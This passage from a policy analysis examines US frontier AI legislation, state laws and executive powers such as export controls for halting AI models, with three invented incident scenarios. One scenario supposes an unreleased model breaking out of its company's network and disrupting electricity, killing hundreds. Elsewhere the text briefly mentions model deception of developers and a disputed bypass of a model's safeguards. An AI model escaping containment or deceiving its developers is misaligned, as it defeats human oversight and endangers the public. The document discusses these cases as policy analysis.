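One reasonable argument for that restriction is that companies submit models voluntarily and might refuse if the results could lead to penalties. But if a test found something dangerous, officials could warn the developer and the National Security Council, while a regulator would probably have to establish the danger from other evidence before acting. The bill would make voluntary testing more secure, but it could make it harder to turn that testing into regulation later.

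H.R. 9363 would give the center stronger legal protection than it has now, because a later secretary could not abolish it or move it out of NIST without another statute. The secretary could study whether the center should become a separate agency within the department, but would have to send the results to Congress. However, the bill sets no minimum number of staff, and Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million a year that it authorizes.

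The protection would also expire five years after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the section would lapse in December 2031, nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the draft authorizes funding. Congress would have to pass another law to keep the center's statutory basis. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies' risk of termination is greatest at about five years. A secretary might be able to keep the office running under the department's general authority, as before the bill, but the office would again depend on that secretary's support.

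A unanimous committee vote shows that members of both parties are comfortable with a testing office that cannot regulate. Even so, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Another bill to codify CAISI, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a larger draft bill incorporated the Innovation Act's text.

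### Bills that would let the government block a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that larger draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have regulated frontier developers but also overridden many state AI laws. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that overriding those state laws would make it harmful overall.

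On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other members from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill, H.R. 9925, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter duties for larger developers. It would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The original bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure (Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER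 Act Is Congress's Best*).

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Two other proposals appeared in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff (D) introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. They had released an outline two weeks earlier in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

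The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body created | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Power to block models | The government could block a dangerous model | A developer would need approval before release | The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model |
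| Support from both parties | None among formal sponsors | None | One Republican backer |

Each of these proposals would create a power that no executive order has given anyone. The MONITOR Act is closest to how the government treats new medicines, because a developer would need permission to release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards. The government would have to step in to stop a release, so the release could go ahead if officials were slow or unsure.

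The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require models to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them both before a company used them internally and before it released them. Internal use matters because AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. CAISI could require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, such as breaking into a company's computers.

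If Congress adopted this draft, CAISI, which companies now work with voluntarily, would gain the power to restrict them. CAISI is a small testing center and would need many more staff and more expertise to do that well. Its inspectors would also depend on developers for access to the models and for some technical knowledge, a common problem for safety regulators.

The timing in the draft SAFE AI Act is a weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months after the bill became law. The Homeland Security Department took in most of its agencies much faster, but those agencies already had staff and legal powers. An AI regulator would first have to write standards and train evaluators.

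Other members of Congress have proposed different approaches. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for legislation that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

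None of the three main proposals had become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, so sponsors may find more support when they reintroduce their bills, but Trump could still veto them.

### Three states that have legislated

While Congress debated, three states passed similar laws for frontier developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks.

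California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report incidents, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which the other two laws do not require.

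Courts can enforce these laws, unlike the September accord. The Illinois audits resemble what the six companies promised Trump, except that a company that dropped them would be breaking the law. But the laws mainly require disclosure and do not create a general system of approval before release. Their definitions also differ from those in federal proposals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, for example, that the California and New York laws count some of a model's attempts to deceive its developer as safety incidents, while the draft Great American AI Act did not.

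Congress can override state laws like these by statute, and some of its members have tried. In June 2025 Senate Republicans proposed making broadband funding conditional on states observing a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look for federal funds they could withhold from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect the following month. A year later, none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override a stronger state law.

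## Which route a serious AI incident would probably take

After a serious AI incident, the president or a Cabinet secretary would probably take the first federal action, using a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Congress has not given anyone a general power to approve or block AI models. But export controls, the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and government contracts all give the executive branch some control over the companies that build AI models.

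| Power | What it lets officials do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a license before a company shares controlled technology with foreigners | Americans' use of a model at home |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first, demand information, and perhaps direct how companies allocate services | No clear power to keep a product off the market |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with a foreign connection after the president declares a national emergency | Purely domestic business |
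| Procurement | Set the terms of government contracts, or stop buying | Sales to everyone else |

### The letter that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

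The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. In July, the department's export-control chief told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). By then officials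 were describing the controls as temporary.

The law probably did not reach this far. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the department's rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

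Even if the letter was lawful, it affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans.

Export controls on chips have a firmer legal basis. On November 19, 2026, a new rule took effect three days after the department filed it, with public comments to follow. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a license if they know advanced chips will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined power. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

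The same rule removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created. It would therefore help after an incident involving a Chinese model running on rented American chips, but it does not regulate what an American developer trains or releases in the United States.

### Powers designed for factories and sanctions

The Defense Production Act gives the president more direct control over American companies, but mainly to make them supply things. Title I lets the president put government orders first, allocate services on conditions he considers necessary, and make a company accept a contract. Title VII lets the government collect information, and Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting requirement.

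Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's right to priority service well established. He thinks the government could make a plausible case for demanding the same model without the contract's restrictions. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be much harder to defend, because the act does not clearly let officials demand a product that a company does not make. Retraining might also raise free-speech objections.

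After an accident, officials would want a company to stop supplying something, and they might argue that the Defense Production Act's power to allocate services lets them deny computing capacity to a dangerous model. Presidents have hardly used that power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about it. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense. Computing capacity might qualify, but a judge could still doubt that Congress meant a law for increasing production to be used to cut off supply for safety reasons.

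The International Emergency Economic Powers Act suits an incident that begins abroad. Once the president declares a national emergency, the Treasury can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The act is much weaker against an American developer. As Harvard Law Review points out, the act also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

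The Supreme Court limited the act further on February 20, 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Trump had used the act's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on goods from around the world. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the act's words "cannot bear such weight." The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant. A president who tried to license American AI models under the same act would face a similar objection.

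Hegseth dropped the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act within days and used procurement instead. The administration named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the designation went beyond the statute and that the findings behind it did not hold up. Even a lawful ban would have ended only Anthropic's federal business, and the company released Fable 5 a few months later. Procurement would work better for setting conditions, such as outside safety tests of any model the government buys.

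### Predictions of a rushed response

On May 26, 2026, seventeen days before the Commerce letter, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) predicted that the government would improvise its response to an AI incident. Trump had just called off the signing of his order on advanced AI, about three hours before the ceremony, after Sacks telephoned that morning to pass on industry fears that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that when an AI-enabled cyberattack came, a White House under pressure would have no orderly process to follow and would probably overreach. They thought opponents of a careful process now were in effect choosing "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later.

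The June letter fits this prediction fairly well, although officials were responding to a disputed weakness, not an attack. Trump had already signed the order, but agencies had until August to design the review process.

In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden White House, made a similar complaint about the letter. He credited the administration with recognizing a real danger but thought it was being "very reactive". He also had some sympathy for its position. Officials under Biden spent a year discussing a single rule on AI exports, so a full set of domestic rules would be hard to write well in a hurry.

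LawAI, a research group on law and AI, recommends that governments prepare by quickly adopting policies that improve safety without hindering innovation much, so that they can still make good decisions as AI advances. It calls this approach "radical optionality".

Preparation also has drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a 90-day government review would delay companies that took part, that CAISI might not have the staff for it, and that officials could favor some companies by choosing who gets early access. They still think the danger justifies accepting these drawbacks. The order Trump signed a week later reduced the review to at most 30 days.

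### Three invented incidents

Any forecast of the government's next response is based on a handful of disasters. When Congress passed a major law after one, it took from 69 days, for airport screening, to more than three years, for the intelligence director. The laws that followed the Scotia mine explosions and Hurricane Katrina, and the one that created the Department of Homeland Security after September 11, took between 13 and 20 months. Congress never passed a law to establish the new offshore bureaus after Deepwater Horizon or the cyber board after the SolarWinds attack.

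The odds below are rough judgments based on that record and on the politics of late 2026.

| Incident | Likely first instrument | Time to first action | Chance of a statute within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign criminals misuse an American model | Export-control letter, or the threat of one | Hours or days | About one in five |
| A Commerce official holds back a warning | Secretarial order | About a month | About one in ten |
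| A model kills Americans with no foreign involvement | Pressure for a pause, then an executive order | Days or weeks | About even |

### When existing powers are enough

Suppose a criminal group abroad gets around an American model's safeguards and uses the model to shut down hospital computers in several states. The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can cut off access.

Someone in the government would probably call the company and ask it to withdraw the model. If it refused, Commerce could send another letter like the one in June. The legal case would be stronger this time, because the attackers were foreign and the harm was real. The company could challenge the letter, but it would probably comply first, as Anthropic did.

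Congress would then have little reason to hurry. If it passed anything, it would most likely pass a short provision extending export controls to foreign remote access, perhaps attached to the annual defense bill. The House approved a separate bill to do that, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. A delay of one to two years seems plausible. A court ruling that remote access is not an export could shorten the delay, because the president would lose a power he had already used and would want Congress to restore it.

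The forecast changes if the developer has published the model's weights. Copies would be on computers around the world, and officials could not recall them by letter. McGuire said he could not see how the administration, by its own reasoning, could allow an openly available model as capable as Mythos. After an attack with such a model, officials could only restrict the next release, and they would probably need a new law to do that domestically.

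### When the department is part of the problem

Suppose CAISI's testers find that a model can help people make a biological weapon. A senior Commerce official delays their warning because the department is helping the model's developer win contracts abroad. A terrorist then uses the model, and an inquiry finds the delayed warning.

The Commerce Department does have both roles. The mission of the agency that runs its export controls includes national security and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". The Secretary of Commerce could respond much as Interior Secretary Ken Salazar did 29 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, with an order giving CAISI its own chain of command. CAISI has no founding statute to prevent this, and it is far smaller than the offshore agency was, so separating it should take months rather than the 500 days the Interior Department needed.

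The president might also move decisions elsewhere without changing who holds the legal power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule and directed the work, although Commerce issued it. After a scandal, the White House could have another department judge CAISI's results and leave the Commerce secretary to sign.

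These steps would probably reduce demand for a statute, as Salazar's order may have done. If Congress acted at all, a reasonable guess is that it would take two to three years.

If the bill to codify CAISI passed before the incident, the secretary could still have the center's director report to a different official within NIST, but could not move the center out of NIST.

An investigative commission could make legislation more likely, provided it reported while the public was still paying attention, as the 9/11 Commission did. The commission on Deepwater Horizon reported after press coverage had faded.

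Party control also affects the route. *Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January, their committee chairs can call Commerce Department officials to testify, but Trump could still veto a bill that moved CAISI out of the department.

### When people demand a license

In a final scenario, an American company is using an unreleased model for its own research. The model breaks out of the company's network and disrupts electricity supplies during a cold spell, and several hundred people die. Everyone who used the model was American.

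No existing power fits this case well. An export-control letter could keep the company's foreign employees away from the model but would leave its American staff free to continue. The Defense Production Act could support demands for information, so an executive order would probably revive something like Biden's reporting requirement. The president would also ask the leading companies to pause similar work, and most would find it hard to refuse. If he ordered a general pause without statutory authority, he would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills, though a frightened company might obey anyway.

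Congress could start from bills its members have already drafted, which would let the government block a dangerous model. If Trump supported one of them, Congress could plausibly pass it in three to twelve months. Bush's support had that effect in 2002 and 2004. The chance of a statute within two years would then be perhaps three in four. If Trump remained opposed, it would be closer to one in five, since a veto would probably delay the law until after he left office. The estimate of even odds assumes a disaster of this size would have about a 50 percent chance of changing his mind.

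Companies could affect both the timing and the content of the government's response. Days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found "unacceptable risks". But the phone call in May suggests that people in the industry who oppose mandatory rules can also reach the president. A developer might support licensing only if Congress overrode state laws. That condition could reduce support for the bill, as other divisive measures did for the offshore drilling bill in 2010.

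A commission would be less clearly helpful here. It could settle technical questions about how the model escaped, but it would also give undecided legislators a reason to wait.

The government would still be far from a working licensing system after Congress passed a law. Suppose the accident happened in March 2027 and Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act nine months later. Apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of the act's measures would not start until June 2029, five months into a new president's term.

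### Does Congress simply follow the president?

Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that legislatures cannot lead in a crisis. The executive branch has better information and can act at once, so by the time Congress debates the matter, the president has usually acted and is asking for more power. Legislators who refuse may be blamed for what happens next, so they tend to grant broad authority. Judges also hesitate to overrule officials while the danger is fresh. In Posner and Vermeule's view, elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than the law does.

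The 2008 financial crisis supports much of this. On September 20, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for power to buy up to $700 billion in troubled mortgage assets. Congress passed a law 13 days later. The Treasury then spent much of the money on bank shares, and Bush lent some of it to carmakers after a separate rescue bill failed in the Senate.

But in these cases Congress followed the president's timing more closely than his terms. The House voted down an earlier version of the 2008 bailout, and the final law released the money in stages and created a special inspector general. Bush got his Homeland Security Department only after a long fight over employees' rights, and the Pentagon's allies in Congress reduced the powers of the intelligence director he had asked for.

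Other scholars disagree that law matters so little. In *Law and the President*, a 2012 review of the book, Richard Pildes argued that presidents usually try to obey the law, partly because the public and their own officials expect it. If so, legal limits are one source of the political pressure that Posner and Vermeule describe. Stephen Holmes had earlier challenged the idea that emergencies call for fewer rules. He pointed out that hospital emergency staff follow strict procedures because people under pressure make mistakes. His argument supports writing a procedure for halting AI models before anyone needs it.

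*Learning Resources* gives some support to both sides. The Supreme Court ruled against a president who had declared an emergency, but lower courts had paused their own rulings, so importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the case. A wrongly withdrawn AI model might likewise be out of date before its developer won in court.

The events of June 2026 fit the first half of the theory, because the executive branch acted within days of Fable's release without waiting for Congress. But 176 days after the letter, Congress had not given the executive branch any new power over AI models. A disputed flaw in one company's product may have been too small a crisis to test the theory properly.

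### Who could stop the official who stops a model?

An order is easier to undo than a statute, which is an advantage if the official who signed it was wrong. The restrictions on Fable and Mythos were temporary, and lifting them did not require a vote in Congress. But the secretary who could lift them had imposed them on one company by private letter, without published standards. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls for other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon, so it had some reason to suspect a grudge.

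A statute could require officials to publish a finding, treat equally dangerous models alike and allow a quick appeal. Amodei asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" along with the power to block models. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to turn frontier models on and off.

Congress could also write a bad law and be unable to fix it. A bill passed in the weeks after a disaster might give the Commerce Secretary wide discretion, and later presidents would inherit that power even if the fear behind it proved exaggerated. Giving the power to an independent commission instead would offer less protection than it once did, because since *Slaughter* the president can probably remove commissioners at will. If the law required licenses, large developers might defend a system that smaller rivals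 could not afford. It would then be hard to repeal, for the same reasons that statutory agencies tend to last.

On balance, a carefully limited statute seems safer than continued reliance on orders. Commerce has already made a company withdraw two models, so refusing to legislate would not keep that power from the government. A statute could at least specify when the government may use it and who reviews the decision. The choice would be closer if the government could not force a withdrawal without new legislation.

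### Expiry dates

Congress can reduce the risk from a hasty law by adding an expiry clause, which ends a power on a set date unless Congress votes to renew it.

The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950. In 1953 Congress let four of the law's seven original titles expire, including powers to requisition property and control wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. But Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, and regular renewal has not kept it narrow. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

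Surveillance law has a similarly mixed record. After September 11, Congress set 16 provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But one of the other two expired in 2015, which gave critics leverage, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records as part of the deal to restore the expired provision.

An expiry date can also discourage misuse. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the production act against American companies would destroy support for it in both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). The warning had some force because the act was due to expire that September. A House committee backed another safeguard in April, voting 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act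 for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. An AI accident could still qualify if the president declared a national emergency.

Useful powers can also lapse by accident. The Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can continue with existing ones. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats has also lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

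Under a stopgap bill, both laws were due to expire again on December 11, 2026, along with most government funding (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that another temporary extension was the most likely outcome. If the funding talks failed, officials could face an AI-enabled cyberattack that month without either law because of a dispute over unrelated spending.

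Congress could make each order to halt an AI model expire quickly but make the testing office permanent. An official who wanted to keep a model offline after, say, 60 days would have to produce new evidence, and the testers who could supply it would not risk losing their jobs if Congress missed a renewal deadline.
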